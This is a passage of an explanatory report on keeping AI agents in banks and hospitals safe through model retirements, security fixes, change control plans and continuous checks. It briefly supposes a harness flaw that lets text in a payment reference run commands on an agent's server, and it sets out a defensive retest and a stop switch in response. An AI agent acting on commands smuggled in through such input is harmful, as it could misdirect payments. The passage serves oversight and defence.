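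Automatic model upgrades suit regulated institutions badly. When Microsoft retired one version of GPT-4o in its service for US government customers on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-4.1 where it had a matching offering, but left customers with reserved capacity to migrate themselves. An agent on the standard service keeps working, but on a model that the agency may never have tested. If the retired model stopped working instead, staff would notice within minutes, and any payments the agent handled would wait. For an agent that finds urgent test results in a hospital, continuing on an untested model might be less harmful than stopping.

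The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In its summer list, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Providers also retire test tools. OpenAI's own evaluation product was due to close on 30 November 2026, so a bank that kept its scenarios there had to move them before it could run any comparison. Providers can remove settings too. Anthropic's interface of 21 October 2026 no longer has the randomness control that the newest Claude model did not accept in Han's tests, so a bank that moves to that interface loses the control even on an older model.

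Agents that staff build in a chat application get less protection. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks after announcing the removal, but did not change software developers' access. OpenAI said business customers could keep it in their custom assistants until 3 April.

Rollback restores the software, but someone still has to find any bad repairs the new version drafted. The bank also has to check whether anything else has changed since the old version last ran, because the old model may never have passed a test with, for example, a new directory format.

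### When a fix cannot wait

Suppose the maker of the harness discloses a flaw that lets text in a payment reference run commands on the agent's server. Attackers can read the announcement too, so the bank cannot wait seven weeks for a retest. Returning to an older version doesn't help because it has the same flaw.

The safest response is to stop the agent, but then staff have to draft 400 repairs a day by hand. If the department cannot do that, the bank can install the fix the same day after a short test. In this test, engineers repeat the attack to confirm that it fails, export the permissions, run every prohibited-action scenario and try the stop switch. The agent then returns at the pilot's volume of 40 payments a day while the rest of the retest continues. A manager who did not write the fix approves this arrangement, and the approval expires after ten working days so the arrangement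 cannot become permanent.

Suppliers often ship a security fix together with new features or a new model, so the bank has to accept an untested agent to get the fix. The agreement should require the supplier to ship security fixes separately. A supplier will reasonably refuse to let customers defer these fixes, because one unpatched customer may endanger others. The bank should instead rely on its right to suspend the service.

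Providers can also retire models quickly. OpenAI's notice periods do not apply where safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement, though the company says it will still give as much notice as reasonably possible. A bank that cannot return to manual work needs a second model that has already passed the full set of tests, and must repeat those tests whenever the agent's instructions or tools change.

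### Changes agreed in advance

American medical device law offers a model for routine updates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device before the maker can sell the new version. A December 2022 change in the law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In December 2024, the FDA published final guidance on these plans for software that uses AI. The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

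For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the retrained version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of scans. The FDA's procedure does not cover most hospital agents that handle billing or appointments, because they are not medical devices, but a hospital or bank can adopt the same approach.

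Adeyemi could sign a plan that lets engineers reword the agent's instructions without returning to her if the agent still meets every floor and the interval for any fall in the pass rate stays within two points. Such a plan suits model updates less well, because the bank has no say in the next release of a hosted model and cannot describe it beforehand, whereas a device maker chooses its own training data and knows what it intends to change. The bank can fix only the test in advance, and a test may omit what changes, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

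The EU's AI Act also treats planned and unplanned changes differently. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

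An institution that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider. A bank could take on these duties by replacing the model in an agent it bought to assess personal loans, or by adapting a general-purpose agent to decide who gets credit. The payments agent is not high-risk, so the rule does not apply to it. The legal threshold would be a poor substitute for an invalidation list in any case, because an update might leave a system compliant with the Act but below one of the bank's floors.

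### Events, the calendar and continuous checks

Han argues that institutions should renew an agent's authority when something material changes, not only on a fixed date, because losses of reproducibility cluster around updates rather than building up gradually. The argument is persuasive for updates that the institution knows about. However, the study cannot rule out drift between releases, because Han measured the hosted model only at four releases.

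An event-driven review starts only when someone notices the event. Suppose the hosted model gets worse but its version name stays the same, and the agent drafts eight more bad repairs a day. If the bank checks every 30 days, the fault will last an average of 15 days before a check and produce 120 extra bad repairs. With no scheduled review, the fault could continue until customers complain.

In July 2026, Levy and Berger proposed a form of continuous assurance that combines scheduled checks with checks after a change. They start by mapping everything an agent depends on, then write a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software can check. For the payments agent, the conditions might be that the account directory responds, a test query returns today's entry, the notes tool accepts a note in the expected format, each draft cites a source, and the named owner still works in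 the department. Failures go to the owner and, if the agent does important work, also to an administrator, who may restrict the agent until somebody fixes the problem.

These checks are good at finding broken connections, expired permissions and missing owners, but much weaker at detecting poor judgement. If the bank runs 50 fixed scenarios every morning, a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 93% adds one failure a day on average, which nobody would notice, while a fall to 70% would stand out. Levy and Berger do not claim that the checks prove answers are correct, and they have not yet measured how many faults the checks miss or how many false alarms they raise. They also warn that more frequent checks cost more and create more noise.

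In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. They also suggest that, instead of continuing by default, a profile should lapse after a set number of days unless the institution renews it with fresh information. That way, an agent everyone has forgotten about loses its approval.

A seven-week retest can't be repeated every month, so monthly renewal has to use lighter evidence. The bank could compare the agent's current permissions and versions with the go-live file, and review the month's planted errors, blocked actions and payment volumes. Even these lighter reviews become a burden at scale. A bank with 200 agents would need 2,400 renewals a year, and managers who sign ten a day may become as inattentive as tired operators. Monthly renewal makes sense for an agent that can move money, and yearly renewal for one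 that suggests email subject lines.

Scheduled reviews can also catch a gradual decline that event-driven reviews miss. If the bank compares each update only with the previous version and tolerates a one-point fall each time, five updates can lower the pass rate from 95% to 90% without any of them failing. The scheduled review should compare the current agent with the one that Adeyemi first approved. That agent's model may no longer be available by then, so the bank has to keep the original result for every scenario.
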